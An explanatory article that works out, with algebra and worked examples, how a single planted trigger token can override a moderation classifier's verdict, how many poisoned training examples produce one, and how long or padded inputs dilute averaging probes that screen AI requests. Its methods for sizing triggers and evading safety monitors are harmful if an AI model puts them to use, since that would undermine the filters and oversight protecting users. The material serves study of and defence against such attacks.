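# Backdoor attacks on text classifiers with trigger tokens: how one token can override a content-moderation verdict

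## How a simple text classifier reaches a verdict, and what a backdoor is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Online platforms use classifiers to moderate posts. The classifier labels each message "safe" or "unsafe", and the platform publishes or blocks it accordingly. Companies that run AI models can screen users' requests and the models' answers in the same way. A backdoor is a fault that an attacker deliberately plants in a classifier. The classifier works normally on nearly every text, but when a text contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger, it returns the label the attacker chose, regardless of the rest of the text.

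The mechanism is easiest to see in a very simple classifier whose whole calculation fits on half a page. The language models that now do much moderation work are far more complicated, and experiments are needed to find out how much of this explanation applies to them.

### From a message to a verdict

Suppose someone sends the message "I will hurt you". The classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this message, each of the four words is one token. The classifier then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, in a table covering its whole vocabulary. Real embeddings have from about ten to several hundred numbers, but two are enough to show the procedure, and the values below are invented.

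| Token | Embedding | Token score |
|---|---|---|
| I | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.0 |
| will | (0.0, 0.2) | −0.2 |
| hurt | (2.4, −0.6) | 7.8 |
| you | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.8 |

Mean pooling then averages the four embeddings into a single vector, (0.7, 0.0). A message of four hundred tokens would also become one pair of numbers, and the rest of the classifier uses only that pair.

The last layer is the linear head. It consists of a weight vector $w$ and a single number $b$, the bias, both of which come from training. The head multiplies the pooled vector by the weights, entry by entry, adds up the results and then adds the bias. With $w = (3, -1)$ and $b = -1$, the message gets $3 \times 0.7 - 1 \times 0.0 - 1 = 1.1$. This raw score is the logit, $z$. A positive logit leans towards "unsafe" and a negative one towards "safe". The logistic function turns it into a probability:

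$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

For $z = 1.1$, the probability is about 0.75. If the platform blocks every message with a probability of at least 0.5, equivalent to a logit of at least zero, the verdict is "unsafe". Replacing "hurt" with "call", which has an embedding of (0.0, 0.6), lowers the logit to −1 and the probability to 0.27, so the platform allows the message.

Nothing in this calculation mixes one token with another, so it can also run in a different order. Multiply each embedding $e_t$ by the weights first, which gives the token score in the right-hand column of the table, and then average the scores over the $n$ tokens:

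$$z = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} w \cdot e_t$$

The answer is still 1.1, but we can now see where it came from. "Hurt" contributed 7.8 to the sum and the other three words only 0.6 combined, so one token decided the verdict, in this case correctly. Whether a planted token can do the same depends on its score, the length of the message and what the other tokens contribute.

Two systems from the mid-2010s are the standard examples of this design. Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification*, described this pipeline under the name "neural bag-of-words" and then improved on it with the deep averaging network, which inserts extra layers between the average and the linear head. The extra layers raised accuracy from 83.6 to 86.3 per cent on a test of positive and negative film reviews. With these layers, the tokens' contributions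 no longer simply add up as in the sum above, but all the network's information about a text still passes through the average. Averaging discards word order, so a model of this kind may take "You'll be more entertained getting hit by a bus", an example from Iyyer and colleagues, for praise because of the one word "entertained". A single word with a strong score can mislead even a classifier that no attacker has tampered with.

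The other example is fastText, which Joulin, Grave and colleagues at Facebook described in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016). It averages word embeddings and applies a linear classifier with one weight vector for each label. With two labels, this is equivalent to the procedure above, where $w$ is the difference between the two weight vectors. fastText can also store embeddings for pairs of adjacent words, so it captures a little word order and can give a two-word phrase its own score. On a large set of Amazon reviews, one pass through the training data took fastText 10 seconds on an ordinary processor, while a 29-layer convolutional network took 7 hours on a graphics card. fastText reached 94.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.7 per cent for the best network of that type. A platform with millions of messages to screen can easily justify losing about one percentage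 point of accuracy for that speed.

The platform sets the threshold separately from training, and its choice trades one kind of mistake against another. At a threshold of 0.9, the threat in the example, which scored 0.75, would get through. When harmful text passes, somebody receives the threat, or an AI model gives dangerous instructions to the person who asked for them. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text, so people lose legitimate posts and users with ordinary questions get refusals. If there are enough false alarms, the operators will start to ignore the filter or switch it off.

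### The two conditions for a backdoor

Most later work follows a definition from research on images. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who pays an outside party to train a neural network and, not fully trusting that party, tests the network on held-out data before accepting it. A backdoored network must reach the user's target accuracy on that data, and on inputs that contain the trigger, it must return the attacker's label where an honestly trained network would have returned a different one. In the paper's best-known demonstration, the trigger was a sticker that made the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign; in a text classifier, the trigger is a token.

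Researchers check the two conditions with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of texts without the trigger that the classifier labels correctly. Attack success rate is, in the wording of Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, the percentage of triggered texts that the model puts in the attacker's class. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, made the denominator explicit. They count only texts whose true label differs from the attacker's, because a text that deserved the label anyway proves nothing. For an attacker who wants harmful messages to pass, the calculation is

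$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{harmful texts labelled "safe" once they contain the trigger}}{\text{all harmful texts tested}}$$

Neither number means much without the other. A classifier that calls everything safe has a perfect attack success rate, and nobody would deploy it.

An untampered classifier also has an attack success rate above zero, because some of its ordinary mistakes happen to favour the attacker. Yang and colleagues measured the rate on untampered models and got 8.96 per cent on one set of film reviews, 2.88 per cent on Amazon reviews and close to zero on two tasks that compare pairs of sentences. A rate of 9 per cent on those film reviews would therefore be no sign of tampering. The relevant figure is the gap between the suspect model's rate and a clean model's.

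"Unchanged" clean accuracy also needs explaining. Gu and colleagues required only that the model meet the user's accuracy target, and their street-sign detector lost less than 1 per cent accuracy on clean images. Yang and colleagues could guarantee more because they altered only the trigger's embedding. If a text does not contain that token, the classifier never looks up the altered row, so its output is exactly the same as before.

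This is also why ordinary testing misses a backdoor. A test set is a sample of the texts that the classifier normally meets, and the attacker picks a trigger that those texts rarely contain. Suppose a test set of 10,000 messages happens to include the trigger twice, and the classifier gets both messages wrong. Accuracy falls by 0.02 percentage points, too little to notice. A larger sample of the same traffic contains the trigger in the same proportion, so the measured accuracy falls no further. The attacker doesn't need to see the test data, only to guess which tokens are rare. The tester's task is harder, because finding the backdoor directly requires knowing the trigger or searching for it, and it could be any token in the vocabulary.

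### Adversarial inputs and ordinary poisoning

Backdoors are easy to confuse with two other attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the current reference for the vocabulary. It sorts attacks first by whether they happen during training or after deployment.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified so that a deployed model gets it wrong. The model itself is unchanged. A sender who respells "hurt" so that the lookup table no longer finds it is using a very crude method, and crude methods seem to be common. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that found 100 adversarial examples among some 4,600 pages the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than using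 optimisation algorithms.

Gu and colleagues described adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". Someone who writes an adversarial input has to find a weakness the model already has, whereas someone who plants a backdoor chooses the trigger in advance and creates the weakness. This difference affects what a defender should do. Gu and colleagues also expected backdoors to remain a threat even if adversarial inputs could be prevented because, they argued, people build neural networks to recognize properties of an input and treat them specially.

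A backdoor and an accidental weakness can look the same from the outside, though. Vassilev and colleagues describe universal evasion attacks, in which a single small perturbation fools an image classifier with no backdoor on most images. The counterpart in text would be a token that training accidentally gave an extreme score. Anyone who discovered it could use it like a trigger. The difference is whether somebody put the weakness there, and the classifier's behaviour alone may not show that.

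Backdoors are also closely related to poisoning, the general name for attacks on training. In what Vassilev and colleagues call availability poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model worse overall, until it is useless. One early attack fed a spam filter spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. Attacks like this usually show up in the standard accuracy figures because they do so much damage. Gu and colleagues made the same point about an attack on a jointly trained model, in which poisoning 10 per cent of the data caused one class to be misclassified 99 per cent of the time. They noted that a validation set would probably have exposed the attack before anyone used the model. Targeted poisoning changes the verdict only on a few inputs that the attacker chose in advance, whereas a backdoor works on any input that contains the trigger.

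### Who could plant one

The weakest attacker able to plant a backdoor can only add examples to the training data. Dai and Chen assumed such an attacker, who alters a small part of the data, knows nothing about the model's design and never touches the training process or the finished model. This could be an insider who maintains a trusted dataset or a contractor who collects or labels the texts. Ordinary users also have some of this access when a company retrains its classifier on incoming messages, although users who only send messages control the text and not the label.

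Outsiders have exploited that opening. Vassilev and colleagues recount how attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter, and how somebody submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to the scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify the family. They mention no trigger in either case, so the incidents are good evidence that outsiders can get examples into a training set, but not that anyone has planted a backdoor that way.

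Editing the weights takes more access but gives a more predictable result. In the simple classifier, the weights are the embedding table and the linear head, so an attacker with write access to one file can set a token's embedding directly. That attacker could be a company that trains models for clients, an employee who handles the model file, or an intruder on the server that stores it. Gu and colleagues let their dishonest trainer do anything, including set the parameters by hand. NIST calls editing the weights directly "model poisoning" and distinguishes it from data poisoning even when the resulting backdoor is the same. Its taxonomy lists control over the training code as a separate capability, which an attacker could use to alter the examples or the weights during training.

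An attacker can also plant a backdoor without going near the victim, by tampering with a model of his own, publishing it in an online repository and waiting for others to download it. Nearly anyone can try this, and building on published models is standard practice. Retraining the model for a new purpose could in principle remove the backdoor, but it did not in an experiment that Gu and colleagues ran with road signs. After a user retrained a tampered US detector on Swedish signs, the trigger still cut accuracy by 25 per cent on average. That was an image model, but the publisher of a text model also has to plant a backdoor that survives whatever the downloader does next. For a simple text classifier, the attacker may publish only the table of embeddings, to which the victim adds his own linear head.

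A backdoor takes effect only when someone puts the trigger into a message. Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at deployment. Controlling the inputs is difficult in many applications but hardly an obstacle in moderation, where the classifier reads text from strangers and the attacker can give the trigger to anyone. An attacker who wants harmless text blocked may not even have to send a message, because other people will type the trigger if it is a political slogan or the name of a rival's product. But a word that many people type also turns up in test sets, so an ordinary accuracy check is more likely to reveal the backdoor.

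## When one token outweighs the rest of a message

An attacker who can edit a classifier's weights can give one token any score. If the classifier averages embeddings, one can calculate with simple algebra how extreme that score must be to outweigh the rest of the message.

The previous section showed that the logit depends on the tokens only through their scores. In *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier*, Zolotov and Kung (2017) proved that any fastText-type classifier has an exact equivalent without a linear head, which stores one number per class for each word and averages these numbers over the words in the text. With two classes, each word needs only one number, its token score. The proof uses no data, so it holds regardless of how the classifier got its weights.

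### The flip condition

Take a message of $n$ tokens whose token scores average $m$. Its logit is $z = b + m$. Now add $k$ copies of a trigger, each with token score $-T$, so that $T$ measures the trigger's strength. The scores summed to $nm$ before and sum to $nm - kT$ afterwards, and there are $n + k$ tokens to divide by:

$$z = b + \frac{nm - kT}{n + k}$$

The verdict is "safe" when $z$ falls below zero. Multiplying through by $n + k$ and rearranging gives the flip condition:

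$$T > \frac{nm + (n + k)b}{k}$$

If $z_0 = b + m$ is the logit before the attack, the right-hand side becomes $nz_0/k + b$. The triggers together must therefore offset the original logit multiplied by the number of tokens in the message, with a small correction for the bias.

Suppose $b = -1$, $m = 3$ and $n = 20$. The original message has a logit of 2 and a probability of 0.88, so the platform blocks it. One trigger changes the verdict only if $T$ exceeds $60 - 21 = 39$. With $T = 45$, the average score drops to $15/21 \approx 0.71$, which gives a logit of −0.29 and a probability of 0.43, so the message goes through. A trigger with $T = 30$ would lower the probability only to 0.61, and the platform would still block the message.

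The formula uses only the sum of the word scores, so twenty mildly threatening words that total 60 have the same effect as one word that scores 60 and nineteen that score zero. The other words can't change the trigger's own score, so they can override it only if their scores add up to more in the opposite direction.

A much weaker trigger is enough for a short message. In "I will hurt you", the four-word threat from the previous section, the scores add up to 8.4, so with the same bias a trigger needs a strength of only $8.4 - 5 = 3.4$. "Hurt" scores 7.8, and among scores of that size a token at −4 would not stand out. An untampered classifier might well contain a few such tokens.

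The strength a trigger needs also depends on the platform's threshold. If the platform blocks every message with a probability of at least 0.3, which corresponds to a logit of −0.85, the trigger in the twenty-token example needs a strength of about 57, so $T = 45$ no longer works. The same calculation applies with the signs reversed when an attacker wants harmless text blocked. To raise a twenty-token message from a logit of −2 to zero, one trigger needs a positive score of 41.

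### Why longer messages resist

In the flip condition, the required strength of a single trigger grows in proportion to $n$. The table keeps $b = -1$ and $m = 3$ and changes only the length.

| Tokens in the message | Strength one trigger must exceed | Logit after one trigger with T = 45 | Copies needed at T = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | −2.36 | 1 |
| 20 | 39 | −0.29 | 1 |
| 50 | 99 | 1.06 | 3 |
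| 200 | 399 | 1.76 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 1,999 | 1.95 | 44 |

In a 200-token message, the trigger that flipped the short message's verdict only lowers the logit from 2 to 1.76. Eight copies lower it to 0.15, and a ninth lowers it to −0.07. The verdict flips when the trigger's share of the text exceeds $z_0/(m + T)$. Here that threshold is 2/48, or one token in 24, for a message of any length.

Repetition makes an attack easier to spot, and a small change to the classifier defeats it. Zolotov and Kung point out that their analysis also covers classifiers that count each distinct word once. In such a classifier nine copies of the trigger weigh as much as one, and the attacker would have to plant nine different tokens. (Repetition can do damage without any attacker, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, found with certain odd tokens in text-embedding models.)

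All this assumes that the longer message is as harmful per word as the short one, but often it isn't. If somebody puts one threatening sentence into a long, harmless text, the number of tokens grows but the sum of the scores doesn't. Suppose we append neutral words, each with a score of zero, to the twenty-token message. After forty of them the average is 1 and the logit is zero, and one more gets the message classified as safe without a trigger. A neutral word is equivalent to a trigger with $T = 0$. Each added token contributes $T - b$ towards a "safe" verdict, so a trigger with $T = 45$ has the same effect as 46 neutral words. Neutral padding can change the verdict only because the bias is negative.

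Researchers on text representation have known about this dilution for years. *Information Aggregation via Dynamic Routing for Sequence Encoding* (2018) describes average pooling as prone to weakening important words as sentences get longer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest probe multiplies each token's activation vector by a weight vector and averages the results, as in the formula above. It missed 13.69 per cent of attack requests in prompts of under 10,000 tokens, but 99.13 per cent when the researchers buried such requests in large amounts of program code. The benign prompts they built in a similar way averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

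Dilution probably explains most of the probes' failures on long attacks. A variant with the same training missed only 1.73 per cent of those attacks when it used the highest value of a running average at test time instead of the plain average. Dilution may not explain every failure, because the probes had trained only on short prompts and activations, unlike the entries of an embedding table, change with the surrounding text. Nobody had planted a trigger in any of these probes, and an attacker would hardly have needed one to get past the plain average.

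### How large the trigger's embedding must be

An attacker who edits the embedding table needs a vector $e$ that produces the score. The dot product equals the length of $w$ times the length of $e$ times the cosine of the angle between them, and a cosine never exceeds 1 in size. Hence

$$\lVert e \rVert \geq \frac{T}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where the double bars mean the length, or norm, of a vector. The bound is tight only when the embedding points exactly opposite to $w$.

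With the two-number embeddings from the previous section, the weight vector $w = (3, -1)$ has a norm of 3.16, so a trigger with $T = 45$ needs an embedding with a norm of at least 14.2. The shortest such embedding is (−13.5, 4.5). Its norm is nearly six times that of "hurt", the most harmful ordinary word, which is at (2.4, −0.6) and has a norm of 2.47. To flip the 200-token message with a single copy, the trigger's embedding would need a norm 51 times that of "hurt", and anyone who sorted the embedding table by norm would find it at the top.

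The example has only two numbers per embedding, which makes the trigger look more conspicuous than it may be in practice. "Hurt" already points almost exactly along $w$, so a trigger can gain almost nothing over it from a better direction. In 300 dimensions, a vector with a random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{300}$, or 0.06, with $w$. Turning such an embedding to point directly against $w$ makes its score about seventeen times as strong without changing its length. In ten dimensions, the factor is closer to three. Trained embeddings are not random, so these factors are only rough guides. A strong trigger is therefore either unusually long or unusually well aligned with $w$, and a check on lengths alone can miss the second kind.

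Ordinary training also seems to use direction. Iyyer and colleagues expected training to lengthen the embeddings of emotionally loaded words like "awesome" and shorten those of words like "the". They found no significant difference in norm between the two groups. Their network had hidden layers, so it had no single $w$, but the result suggests that a word can strongly affect a classifier's output without a long embedding.

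An embedding's length is also meaningful only relative to the others in the same table, because doubling every embedding and halving $w$ leaves all verdicts unchanged. The token score isn't affected by this rescaling, and a defender who has both the table and the linear head can compute it directly for every token in the vocabulary.

The attacker's power is an instance of a more general theorem. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) studies training spread over many machines, each of which sends a vector to a server that combines them. It proves that if the combination is linear, as an average is, a single faulty machine can force the result to be any vector. The machine subtracts the others' weighted contributions from the target vector, divides by its own weight, and sends the result. When a classifier averages token embeddings, the corresponding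 trigger embedding is $(n + 1)u - \sum e_t$, which makes the average of the whole message equal to $u$.

The faulty machine has an advantage over a backdoor because it has access to the other vectors and can send a different one each round. A trigger has the same embedding in every message, which is why the trigger with $T = 45$ works at 20 tokens and fails at 200. But the backdoor attacker doesn't need to hit a particular target, since any pooled vector on the safe side of the threshold will do. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) extends the point to graphs, where one altered embedding can move a weighted mean, a sum or a maximum arbitrarily far. This assumes that nothing limits the size of the embedding, an assumption that a cap on token scores would remove.

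An attacker who edits only the trigger's row does not change the results on clean texts, whether $T = 45$ or $T = 4{,}500$. He can therefore make $T$ large enough for the longest message he expects to send, and the only drawback is that a larger value is more conspicuous. An attacker who uses poisoned examples has to rely on training to produce the score, and training may also change the scores of other tokens.

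This exactness holds only if the token never appears in clean text. When tokens are pieces of words, a piece that looks meaningless by itself may appear inside a surname or a product code, and each appearance shifts the logit by the amount the formula gives.

### Other ways of combining the tokens

Few classifiers in use today follow the simple recipe exactly. The next table shows the strength one trigger must exceed under several alternatives to change the verdict on the same message from "unsafe" to "safe", with $b = -1$ and $m = 3$.

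| How the classifier combines tokens | Condition for one trigger | 20 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the embeddings | T > nm + (n + 1)b | 39 | 399 |
| Sum of the embeddings | T > nm + b | 59 | 599 |
| Mean, rescaled to length 1 (all embeddings parallel to w) | T > nm | 60 | 600 |
| Attention, with half the weight on the trigger | T > m + 2b | 1 | 1 |
| Highest token score | none suffices | – | – |

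A sum differs from a mean only in how much the bias counts. Zolotov and Kung showed that a classifier without a bias assigns the same class when a document's vector is multiplied by a positive number. The formula that Joulin and colleagues gave for fastText has no bias, so its verdicts would be the same with sums as with means. If there is a bias, a sum counts it once, whereas a mean in effect counts it once per token, which explains the gap between 59 and 39. The gap doesn't show that sums are safer, because a classifier trained on sums would learn different scores. The difference is that neutral words don't dilute a sum. Iyyer and colleagues nevertheless chose the average, which did better than the sum in their preliminary experiments.

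Many systems scale the pooled vector to length 1, which *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (2025) describes as usual. Without a bias, this again changes no verdict. With a bias, the logit stays between $b - \lVert w \rVert$ and $b + \lVert w \rVert$, here −4.16 and 2.16, but the lower end is still well inside "safe". If all the embeddings lie along $w$, the trigger has to reverse the direction of the whole sum to change the verdict, and $T = 45$ fails to do so even on the short message.

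Rescaling the pooled vector also gives a trigger another way to work, because directions that contribute nothing to the token score can now affect the verdict. A long embedding at right angles to $w$ has a score of zero but lengthens the pooled vector. When the classifier shrinks that vector back to length 1, the harmful part shrinks with it, and the negative bias outweighs it. A long embedding can therefore still override the verdict, but $T$ alone no longer describes the trigger. Rescaling each token's embedding before averaging would have a different effect, since no token score could then exceed the norm of $w$.

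A classifier that uses only the maximum token score ignores every token with a lower score. Adding a token with a score of −45, or even −4,500, has no effect, so the attack in the worked example fails. However, an attacker can still get harmless text of any length blocked by adding a single token with a score of 1, since $b$ is −1. With a mean, the same attack on a twenty-token message needed a token with a score of 41.

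Maximum pooling more often means taking the largest value in each position of the embeddings, then applying the linear head. For "I will hurt you", the largest values are (2.4, 0.3), which gives a logit of $7.2 - 0.3 - 1 = 5.9$. The trigger that worked for the mean, (−13.5, 4.5), now fails with a logit of 1.7, because the maximum keeps the 2.4 from "hurt" and discards the −13.5. An embedding of (0, 6.3) succeeds because it puts a large value in the position where $w$ has a negative weight. The logit falls to −0.1, and the harmful text passes. Adding neutral words or more copies of the trigger doesn't change its effect. The length effect and the additive token score from the original derivation therefore no longer apply, but one planted vector can still decide the verdict.

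Shen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Baseline Needs More Love*, compared max pooling with mean pooling on ordinary tasks and found similar accuracy. The mean reached 93.59 per cent on Yelp reviews and 73.14 on Yahoo questions, and the maximum reached 93.25 and 72.66. Their classifiers had a hidden layer after the pooling, but when they concatenated the two pooled vectors and used a linear head instead, accuracy fell by only 0.35 points on Yahoo and 0.1 on Yelp. They tested no attacks, but they observed that after training with max pooling, most values in the embedding table were close to zero, which suggested that the model relied on a few key words. Few values in such a table would exceed a large one planted by an attacker.

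Averaging within short windows of neighbouring words and then taking the maximum over the windows raised accuracy on the Yelp reviews to 95.81 per cent. With this method, only the other words in the window dilute a trigger. If the window is five words long, for example, the trigger has to be strong enough to survive averaging over five words, regardless of the length of the message.

Taking the maximum over token scores can cause false alarms, because among hundreds of thousands of tokens, one is likely to score high by accident. MultiMax, one of the Google DeepMind probes designed by Kramár and colleagues, applies several weight vectors, takes the highest token score for each and adds up the results. It missed 0.4 per cent of the attack requests buried in long prompts but raised false alarms on 7.76 per cent of long harmless prompts, compared with 0.5 per cent for the plain average. A version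 with twenty weight vectors missed none of the attacks but flagged 82.14 per cent of the harmless prompts.

The researchers selected a compromise that did better, a probe that takes a weighted average of the token scores in each ten-token window and then uses the highest average. It missed 3.03 per cent of the long attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 1.23 per cent. If token scores were fixed, a trigger could lower only the averages of windows that contained it, so a harmful passage elsewhere would still count in full.

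**Attention.** Instead of weighting all tokens equally, a classifier can learn how much weight each deserves. If the trigger receives a share $a$ of the total weight and the other tokens keep their average score, the logit is $b + (1 - a)m - aT$, and the flip condition becomes

$$T > \frac{(1 - a)m + b}{a}$$

Under mean pooling, which is a special case, one trigger among 21 tokens has $a = 1/21$, and the formula gives 39, as before. If the trigger gets half the weight, a strength of 1 is enough. Attention weights usually come from exponentials, so to hold half the weight against $n$ equally rated tokens, the trigger's attention rating must exceed theirs by $\ln n$, which is 3.0 for 20 tokens and 5.3 for 200. The attacker can therefore set the trigger's attention rating as well as its strength, and the required lead in rating grows with the logarithm of the message's length instead of the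 length itself.

Ordinary training doesn't necessarily produce such ratings for harmful content. After training on short prompts alone, the attention probe of Kramár and colleagues missed 9.98 per cent of short attacks and 87.88 per cent of long ones. After training on long prompts as well, it missed 1.34 per cent of the long attacks.

**Hidden layers.** With extra layers between the average and the head, tokens no longer have fixed scores. Adding $k$ triggers to a message of $n$ tokens still moves the pooled vector a fraction $k/(n + k)$ of the way along a straight line to the trigger's embedding, but there is no longer a simple formula for the point on that line where the verdict changes.

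A trigger token may override the rest of a message more easily in a multilayer network than in a linear classifier. Iyyer and colleagues took the sentence "the film's performances were awesome", replaced the last word with alternatives from "cool" to "the worst", and measured how much the values in each layer changed. The plain average of the word embeddings hardly differed between versions, but the gap between praise and criticism widened with every layer. The experiment used only ordinary words, but a network that magnifies small shifts in the average could also magnify those caused by a trigger. A very long trigger embedding can also work. Their sentiment networks used layers that set negative values to zero and leave positive ones unchanged, and such a network becomes linear far enough out in any direction. If the logit falls along one of those directions, a long enough embedding in that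 direction will bring it below zero.

fastText can also store word pairs, which it averages together with the single words, so the derivation still holds with a larger $n$. A message of 20 words has 19 pairs, which makes 39 items to average. If these also have a mean score of 3, a trigger at the end of the message needs a strength of more than 76, assuming that the new pair it forms scores zero. The guarantee on clean accuracy becomes a little weaker if the trigger is itself a pair. To save memory, Joulin and colleagues assigned pairs to 10 million slots by a fixed rule, so unrelated pairs sometimes share a slot and its embedding. An innocent phrase assigned to the trigger's slot would have the same effect as the trigger.

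Many current embedding models still average their token vectors. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) lists Sentence-BERT, E5 and BGE among them, and argues that averaging inevitably blurs the content of a text with many sentences. The larger difference from the simple classifier comes before the pooling, because these models are transformers, in which each token's vector already depends on the tokens around it. A trigger can therefore add its own vector to the average and also change the vectors of all the other tokens. The flip condition covers only the first of these effects.

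## How training gives a trigger its weight

An attacker who can only add examples to the training data must rely on training to make the trigger strong. In the training method, gradient descent, a program runs the classifier on a labeled text, computes a loss that measures how wrong the answer was, and slightly changes each number in the model to reduce the loss. For a classifier that averages embeddings, the change to the trigger's embedding has a one-line formula.

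### The push from one poisoned example

Let $y$ be 1 for a text labelled "unsafe" and 0 for one labelled "safe". The usual loss for a classifier that outputs a probability $p$ of "unsafe" is the logistic loss:

$$L = -y\ln p - (1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

Its derivative with respect to the logit is $p - y$. The attacker takes a harmful text, inserts the trigger and labels the result "safe". For this poisoned example $y = 0$, so the derivative is $p$ itself. If the text has $N$ tokens including one trigger, the trigger's embedding $e_t$ enters the logit as $w \cdot e_t / N$. The chain rule then gives

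$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_t} = \frac{p}{N}\,w \qquad\text{and the update}\qquad e_t \leftarrow e_t - \eta\,\frac{p}{N}\,w$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. The embedding moves straight against $w$, the direction that gives the most strength for a given length. Each update raises the trigger's strength $T$ by $\eta p \lVert w \rVert^2 / N$. The push is largest when the classifier is sure that the text is harmful, and it fades as the trigger begins to work.

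The same poisoned example pushes every other word in the text against $w$ by the same amount. But a word like "hurt" also occurs in many clean texts labelled "unsafe", and each of those texts pushes the word back along $w$ by $\eta(1-p)/N$. Nothing pushes the trigger back, because a clean text that lacks the token doesn't use its row of the table, so the gradient for that row is exactly zero. The clean data therefore keep the ordinary words roughly in place, and training fits the "safe" label on the harmful text mostly by changing the trigger's row.

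### From a neutral token to a working trigger

For the twenty-token message from the previous section, $b = -1$ and the average token score is 3. We assume that $w$ has a squared norm of 9, close to the 10 of the earlier example, and that the learning rate is 1. We also assume that the trigger starts with a score of zero and that $w$, $b$ and the other embeddings stay fixed. Inserting the trigger lowers the logit from 2 to 1.86 through dilution alone. Each update then raises $T$ by $9p/21$ and lowers the logit by $9p/441$, or $p/49$.

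$p$ starts at 0.86, so the first update lowers the logit by about 0.018. Near the threshold, $p$ is 0.5 and an update lowers the logit by only 0.010. Bringing the logit to zero takes about 132 updates, at which point $T$ has reached 39, the value that the flip condition requires. Reaching a logit of −2, where the classifier is as confident in "safe" as it originally was in "unsafe", takes about 410 more.

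Length matters twice, because a longer message needs a stronger trigger and also gives it a weaker push.

| Words in each poisoned text | Updates needed to flip it |
|---|---|
| 10 | 34 |
| 20 | 132 |
| 50 | 808 |
| 200 | about 12,800 |

The number of updates needed grows roughly with the square of the text's length. Training on short texts barely reduces this number. After 34 updates on ten-word texts, the classifier already labels those texts safe, and each later update strengthens the trigger less. The trigger still needs about 127 updates in total to reach the strength of 39 required for a twenty-word message.

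### Why the count matters more than the share

The 132 updates could come from 132 poisoned texts in a single pass through the data, or from 27 texts in five passes. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of clean texts, so 132 poisoned texts give the trigger the same strength whether they make up 1.3 per cent of a training set of 10,000 texts or 0.013 per cent of a set of a million. Many training programs average the gradient over a small batch of texts, which divides each text's effect on the weights by the batch size, but the size of the whole dataset still makes no difference. This suggests that an attacker needs a certain number of poisoned examples rather than a certain share of the data, an idea that researchers have since tested on language models.

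The argument depends on nothing pulling the trigger's embedding back, and weight decay does exactly that. It adds a penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}$ times the squared length of the parameters, to the average loss, so that every embedding shrinks a little at each step. If poisoned examples make up a share $\varphi$ of the data, the trigger stops growing when the pushes and the decay cancel:

$$T = \frac{\varphi\,p\,\lVert w \rVert^2}{\lambda N}$$

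To keep the twenty-token message at the threshold with $T = 39$ and $p = 0.5$, the poisoned share of the training texts must be 182 times $\lambda$. For $\lambda = 0.00001$, that is 0.18 per cent, or 18 texts in 10,000 and 1,820 in a million. With weight decay, the attack therefore requires a certain share of the texts rather than a fixed number, at least if the decay acts on every row at every step and training runs long enough for the weights to settle. If the program shrinks a row only when its token appears in a batch, the number of clean texts again makes no difference.

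Clean harmful texts that contain the token also work against the attacker. Suppose there are $c$ of them and the attacker adds $P$ similar texts labeled "safe". Their opposing pushes on the token's weight cancel when the predicted probability of "harmful" is $p = c/(c+P)$, so the verdict is "safe" only if $P$ exceeds $c$. If one clean text in 100,000 is harmful and contains the token, the attacker needs more than 10 poisoned examples in a million texts and more than 1,000 in a hundred million. The number needed again grows in proportion to the dataset, but it is a tiny share of it. Clean harmless texts with the token push its weight in the attacker's direction, but only weakly, because the classifier already labels them safe.

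Real training also changes $w$. Each poisoned example shifts the trigger's score in proportion to the squared length of $w$, so if $w$ starts near zero, poisoned examples have little effect early in training. Once $w$ has doubled in length, each one shifts the score four times as much. If $w$ later changes direction, the trigger weakens, because its embedding points against the old $w$. Turning $w$ by 60 degrees without changing its length halves the trigger's strength. The figure of 132 is therefore a guide to which factors matter, and a real training run could need far more or fewer.

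### When the embeddings are frozen

Many developers take a published table of embeddings, freeze it and train only the linear head. Training then cannot change the trigger's embedding. A poisoned example can lower the bias, which shifts every text equally, or it can move $w$ by $-\eta p$ times the text's pooled vector. Both changes also affect clean texts, and training on the clean examples works against them.

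Suppose the trigger's frozen embedding has a length of 2.47, like that of "hurt" in the earlier example, and a score of zero. To give it a strength of 39, training must change $w$ by at least $39/2.47 = 15.8$ along the direction of that embedding, which is five times the original length of $w$. If a clean text's pooled vector extends 0.05 in that direction, its logit moves by 0.79. If it extends 0.5, the logit moves by 7.9 and the verdict may well change. A backdoor in a classifier with frozen embeddings therefore needs a trigger whose embedding points in a direction where the pooled vectors of clean texts extend very little. When embeddings are trained, training can instead adjust the embedding of any unused token, which no other token shares.

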